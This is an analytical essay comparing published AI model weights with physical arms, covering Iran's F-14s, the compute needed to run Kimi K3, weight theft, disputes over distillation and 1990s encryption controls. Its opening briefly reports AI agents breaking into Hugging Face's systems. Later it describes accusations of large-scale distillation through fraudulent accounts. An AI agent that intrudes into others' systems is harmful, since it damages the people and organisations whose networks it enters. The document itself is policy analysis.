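The best-known defensive use of an open model in a real attack was by a company, Hugging Face. It used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the same defences could stop millions of other attacks. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, calls that overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders such as hospitals, which can't change their methods in a week as a ransomware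 gang can. Hugging Face also had AI engineers and computing power on hand, which most hospitals and many small armed forces lack.

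## How copyable weights differ from physical arms

Hugging Face could run GLM-5.2 in July 2026 without help from the Chinese company that developed it. A country that buys a complex weapon, by contrast, usually needs its supplier for years for parts, ammunition and training. Iran bought American F-14 fighters in the 1970s and then lost that support.

### Iran's F-14s after 1979

The F-14 Tomcat was arguably the best fighter in the world when Iran, then a close American ally, ordered 80 in 1974. The first arrived in January 1976, according to Cooper and Bishop, in *A Brief Overview of the F-14A Tomcat in Iranian Service*. The United States delivered 79, along with pilot training, ten years' worth of spare parts, and 284 of the 714 long-range Phoenix missiles Iran had ordered.

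The revolution of 1979 turned Iran into an American adversary. The new government discussed selling its F-14s back, but that November Iranian students seized the US embassy. President Carter then imposed sanctions, partly to keep F-14 parts out of Iran. When Iraq invaded in September 1980, Iran needed the fighters.

The loss of American support did not ground the F-14s at first. Iranian crews soon had the jets working without American technicians, as Farzin Nadimi of the Washington Institute says in Michigan Public's *Airstrikes may have destroyed Iran's last F-14s, ending a long, strange saga* (2026). Pilots who had trained with the Americans, including some the new regime had purged, came back to teach others. By some estimates, Iranian F-14s shot down more than 160 Iraqi aircraft.

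Shortages then reduced the fleet:

| Period | Aircraft in Iran | Usable aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries to 1979 | 79 | No reliable figure |
| War with Iraq, 1980–1988 | 68 at the end | 20–30 |
| 2019 | No reliable figure | About 24 |
| 2025 | About 48 | About 12 |
| Early 2026 | No reliable figure | About 10 |

The figures for 1988 and 2019 come from The National Interest's *Made in USA* (2019), and those for 2025 from Trench Art's *Iran Worked Hard to Keep Its F-14s*. Iran had lost only 11 aircraft by the end of the war, so the fighting explains only a small part of the decline. Iran grounded many of the others and stripped them for parts. It also fired almost all its Phoenix missiles and could not buy more.

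Iran learned to make some components and adapted an American ground-to-air missile for use on aircraft. It bought other parts through front companies, and American courts convicted people who tried to smuggle them. When the US Navy retired its own F-14s in 2006, the Pentagon shredded them to keep parts from reaching Iran.

The jets thus remained useful to Iran throughout its war with Iraq, but the embargo steadily weakened them. In March 2026, Israel said it had destroyed several of the remaining jets, though the aviation analyst Tom Cooper believes some of the targets were wooden decoys.

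### Fighters, weights and chips compared

AI chips have much more in common with an F-14 than weights do.

| Property | F-14 fighter | Published weights | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of another copy | A whole new aircraft | Storage and a download | A whole new chip |
| Wear and loss in use | Crashes, combat and worn parts | None, if one copy survives | Breakdowns, and attacks on data centres |
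| Upkeep | Parts, missiles and trained crews | Software to run the model | Electricity, cooling and repairs |
| Recall | Supplier can withhold parts | Practically impossible | Supplier can withhold new chips |
| Inspection of use | Inspectors can count aircraft | Nobody can find every copy | Inspectors can count chips, but not easily see their work |
| Visibility to rivals | Satellites can see aircraft, or decoys | Rivals can test the same file, but not private changes | Satellites can see large data centres |
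| Alteration by the recipient | Slow and difficult | Fairly quick, with chips and skilled staff | Hardly possible |
| Ageing | Decades | Months | A few years |

Weights still need some upkeep, because the software that runs them has to work with the recipient's chips, but the recipient doesn't depend on the model's developer for this. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) describes how vLLM, a free program for running models, supported Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on the day its weights came out. If vLLM's developers stopped work, anyone could keep using the program or repair it. Replacing a missing F-14 part was much harder for Iran, which had to manufacture or smuggle it.

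Moonshot keeps some legal control over K3. Willison (2026) reports in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that a company that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million in 12 months needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. A cloud company with a business to protect will probably comply, but an armed force may not, as Meta found with Llama.

Recipients can alter a model far more easily than a fighter jet. *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, an outside developer's version of K3, stores each weight in about 2.5 bits. That would shrink the model to roughly 0.9 terabytes, small enough to fit on one server with eight H200 chips. Compressing a model this much usually makes it worse, and Yotta Labs (2026), a company that rents out computing power, warns that there is little room to compress K3 further because its original developer has already compressed it.

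Weights also become outdated much faster than physical arms. Cooper thinks the F-14 was 20 years ahead of its time, and newer fighters took decades to make it obsolete. Moonshot published a better model than K3 only 100 days after releasing K3's weights. But an old model can stay useful against an opponent that hasn't improved. If K3 can break into a badly defended network today, it can still do so next year unless somebody fixes the network.

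### What it takes to run Kimi K3

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, the file would take up

2.8 × 10^12 × 4 / 8 = 1.4 × 10^12 bytes, or 1.4 terabytes.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* confirms that the company released the weights in MXFP4, a 4-bit format. The file is 1.56 terabytes, which is larger than it would be at exactly 4 bits per weight. MXFP4 adds an 8-bit scaling factor to every group of 32 weights, which raises the average to 4.25 bits per weight and the total to 1.49 terabytes. The rest probably comes from parts of the model that Moonshot stored at higher precision.

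A connection of 10 gigabits a second could transfer 1.4 terabytes in about 19 minutes and the actual file, which is slightly larger, in about 21. Few downloads run at full speed, and NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3*, a guide to running the model, says that downloading it can take several hours. The recipient could still have its copy the same day, and the supplier would keep the original.

Running the model is harder. An H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so holding the file takes 12 of them. The chips usually come in servers of eight, which means two servers. A user who posted on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page ran K3 on two such servers. The weights filled 103 gigabytes of each chip, leaving about 8 gigabytes per chip for keeping track of users' requests. The system produced about 17 tokens (words or parts of words) a second for one request, and 147 a second in total for 54 requests at once.

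At 16 chips per copy, the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong could run at most

600,000 / 16 = 37,500 copies.

Nvidia's guide uses 32 H200s for one copy, which would halve the number of copies to 18,750. Moonshot recommends 64 chips, which would reduce it to 9,375. A copy with more chips has more room for users' requests, so fewer copies don't necessarily mean less work.

The generation of chip also makes a large difference. In Nvidia's tests, a GB300 produced about 62 tokens a second and an H200 about 3.5, partly because the H200 can't calculate directly in K3's 4-bit format. On those figures, all 600,000 H200s would match only about 34,000 GB300s at running K3, slightly fewer than G42's first licence allowed. However, the tests used different settings, and the GB300 test used a smaller model to draft answers. The Hugging Face user got about 9 tokens a second from each H200, though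 each request ran slowly. At that rate, the 600,000 H200s would match about 89,000 GB300s.

A recipient without chips can rent them. Hyperstack, a cloud company, ran K3 on 32 older H100s at $64 an hour, or about $560,000 a year. Fighters such as the F-14 can't be rented by the hour, so compute is easier to get than a fighter as long as cloud companies are willing to sell it. The American rule of November 2026 is an attempt to control these rentals.

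Copying a published model is therefore almost free, but running it requires costly compute. Unlike weights, compute still resembles arms because it is scarce, an enemy can destroy it and a supplier can refuse to deliver more. Publishing weights can even increase the chip supplier's bargaining power. Suppose a stock of chips is worth 3 to a recipient that has only a weak model and 10 to one that can download K3. If the recipient has no other source of chips, publishing K3 raises the most that the supplier can demand for them from 3 to 10.

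### Publication and theft

Others can copy a model's capability by downloading published weights, stealing unpublished ones, or training their own model on its answers, which is called distillation. Publication gives everyone the whole model, and theft gives it to the thief and perhaps to anyone the thief passes it to. Distillation transfers only part of the capability.

Unlike the owner of a stolen fighter jet, a developer whose model weights are stolen still has its own copy and may not notice the theft. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began giving its first Llama model to approved researchers, someone posted the weights online. Meta asked websites to take them down, but copies kept circulating. That leak shows little about how well a developer can protect weights it never gives to outsiders, and a state that stole such weights would have good reason to keep quiet.

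Bas and Coe assume that once one side has a new weapon, the other side is at least as likely to get it as before, and usually more likely, because it now knows that the weapon can work and it can spy on the side that has it. Soviet spies obtained American designs for the atomic bomb, but the Soviet Union still had to produce plutonium and build the weapon. A thief who gets a model's weights has the finished model and lacks only the means to run it. Running it requires chips, which, unlike plutonium, can be rented from many companies.

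Export licensing does little against theft of weights, because it restrains only developers and customers that obey the law. This was true of classification 4E091, which briefly covered unpublished weights. A developer's own security matters more against spies.

### The dispute over distillation

AI developers often distill their own large models, using them to train smaller, cheaper ones, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges. The dispute is about developers who distill a competitor's model, against its terms of service, to train a rival.

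OpenAI said in early 2025 that DeepSeek might have improperly distilled its models. It repeated the accusation in a February 2026 memo to a US House committee, saying that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work. The same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. DeepSeek had not publicly answered OpenAI by then, according to *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026).

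In June 2026, Anthropic accused Alibaba of carrying out the "largest known distillation attack" on its models between 22 April and 5 June (Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*). By September, Anthropic had counted nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges, which it attributed to Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and others. It said in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that one case involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class. At the end of September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

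The American government has taken the developers' side. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that sanctions would be "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation that amounted to theft of intellectual property. Commerce officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu that month. According to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against theft, but made no firm commitment.

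Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3's performance. It told a Chinese newspaper in July that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that outside researchers pointed to a lack of evidence for the American claims, and that some praised K3's technical innovations.

Moonshot would have had less than three weeks to learn from Claude Fable 5, which limits that version of the accusation. Fable 5 was on sale for three days in June and again from 1 July, and Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July. Moonshot could have used older American models for much longer.

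Both sides have something to gain. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic cites distillation in arguing for the chip controls it has long supported. Moonshot would rather have credit for its own engineering. The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much capability anyone acquired.

### How much distillation transfers

One of the clearest public tests comes from DeepSeek. In its January 2025 report on R1, a model trained to reason step by step, it described two ways of improving the same open-weight model from Alibaba, which had 32 billion parameters. In one version, the model practised on problems and received automatic feedback. In the other, it learned from about 800,000 examples, most of which R1 had helped to produce. These are the percentages of questions each answered correctly:

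| Test | Practice only | Taught with R1's examples | R1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |

Teaching closed 78 per cent of the gap between practice alone and R1 in mathematics, but only 43 per cent in science. That fits a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, relayed by The Straits Times, which found that distillation can preserve selected skills in a smaller model but can't reproduce a leading model's full capability.

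DeepSeek also owned the teacher model and could see all its reasoning, an advantage a competitor would lack. American developers hide much of their models' reasoning from customers. OpenAI says it stopped an attempt to extract that reasoning and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

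The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February are 20 times as many as DeepSeek's examples, so they could be enough to teach valuable skills, but they would be far too few to build a model from scratch. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. At 2,000 tokens each, the nearly 200 million exchanges would total about 400 billion tokens, less than 3 per cent of V3's training data, and several developers would have had to share them.

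Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that distillation matters most in post-training, which refines how a finished base model performs particular tasks. The large training runs that produce the base model depend on computing power. Blocking distillation should therefore slow small updates first, while limits on computing power should delay the next flagship model.

GLM-5.5, the next flagship model from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), has been delayed. An unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* blamed the delay partly on improved American safeguards against distillation, and expected the new limits on foreign data centres to prolong it. If the source is right, distillation was contributing something that Z.ai couldn't quickly replace. But this is one person's account of one model, and it doesn't show how much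 worse GLM-5.5 would be without training on American models' answers.

A supplier that closes a customer's account can't undo distillation that has already happened. But the customer still needs chips to train and run its new model, so cutting off its compute can limit how much it gains from the distillation.

### A weapon that reaches both sides at once

The northern tribes in the Musket Wars attacked while their rivals still had no muskets. Publishing a model's weights gives neither side such a head start. Of the four balances of power that Bas and Coe describe, it moves the two sides directly from the one where neither has the weapon to the one where both do.

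In an example with the same costs and discount factor as in the Musket Wars, A and B start with equal chances of winning. B will attack if it expects A's chance to rise above about 0.77 in the next period. A secret gift or theft that gave only A a powerful model might raise A's chance to 0.8. If B learned of this in advance, it would attack. If the developer published the model instead, B could use it too. A's chance might still rise to 0.6 because it had more chips, but the two could still settle peacefully.

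Even with the same file, however, the two sides can be unequal. If B had hardly any chips, publishing the weights could raise A's chance almost as much as giving them only to A would. A supplier of computing power could then help B, but more weights would not. Differences in data and skill could also shift the balance, and B would find data and skill harder to buy than computing power.

The model includes only A and B, but published weights also reach criminals and every other state. Publication could make war between A and B less likely while exposing hospitals and banks in both countries to more attackers. A private transfer would expose them to fewer attackers but leave B more afraid of A.

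### The encryption controls of the 1990s

The United States has tried before to control a technology that people could copy. In the early 1990s it classed strong encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996. During the investigation, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a printed book, which the export rules did not restrict.

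American software companies could export weakened versions of their encryption, often with keys of only 40 bits. Such a key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in January 1997 a graduate student using some 250 computers found one in about three and a half hours. A 128-bit key, common in American products, has about 3 × 10^26 times as many possible values. Foreign customers had little reason to accept the weaker version when programmers in other countries could write strong encryption. In January 2000 the US government dropped most of the controls and let companies export strong consumer products after a review.

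This is a good precedent for weights that a developer has already published. Nobody recalled PGP, and Kimi K3 probably won't be recalled either. The Biden administration seems to have accepted this when it exempted published weights from 4E091. Nvidia's H20 also resembles the 40-bit products, because both restrictions gave foreign suppliers a chance to offer something better.

The controls on encryption did have some effect. For years, many people outside the United States used American browsers with weak encryption because that was the version they received. A similar delay could matter more in AI, where models become outdated in months. A government could benefit greatly from keeping a rival's model six months out of date, even if the rival eventually got an equivalent. The weakened products also did lasting harm. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could still make some browsers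 and websites, including American ones, fall back on the old export-grade encryption.

The comparison fails on production and hardware. PGP ran on an ordinary personal computer, and a few capable programmers could write something equivalent from published mathematics. K3 needs a cluster of advanced chips to run well, and training its successor takes far more of them. Because so few companies can make these chips, the American government now has a scarce component of AI to control, which no government had with encryption in the 1990s.
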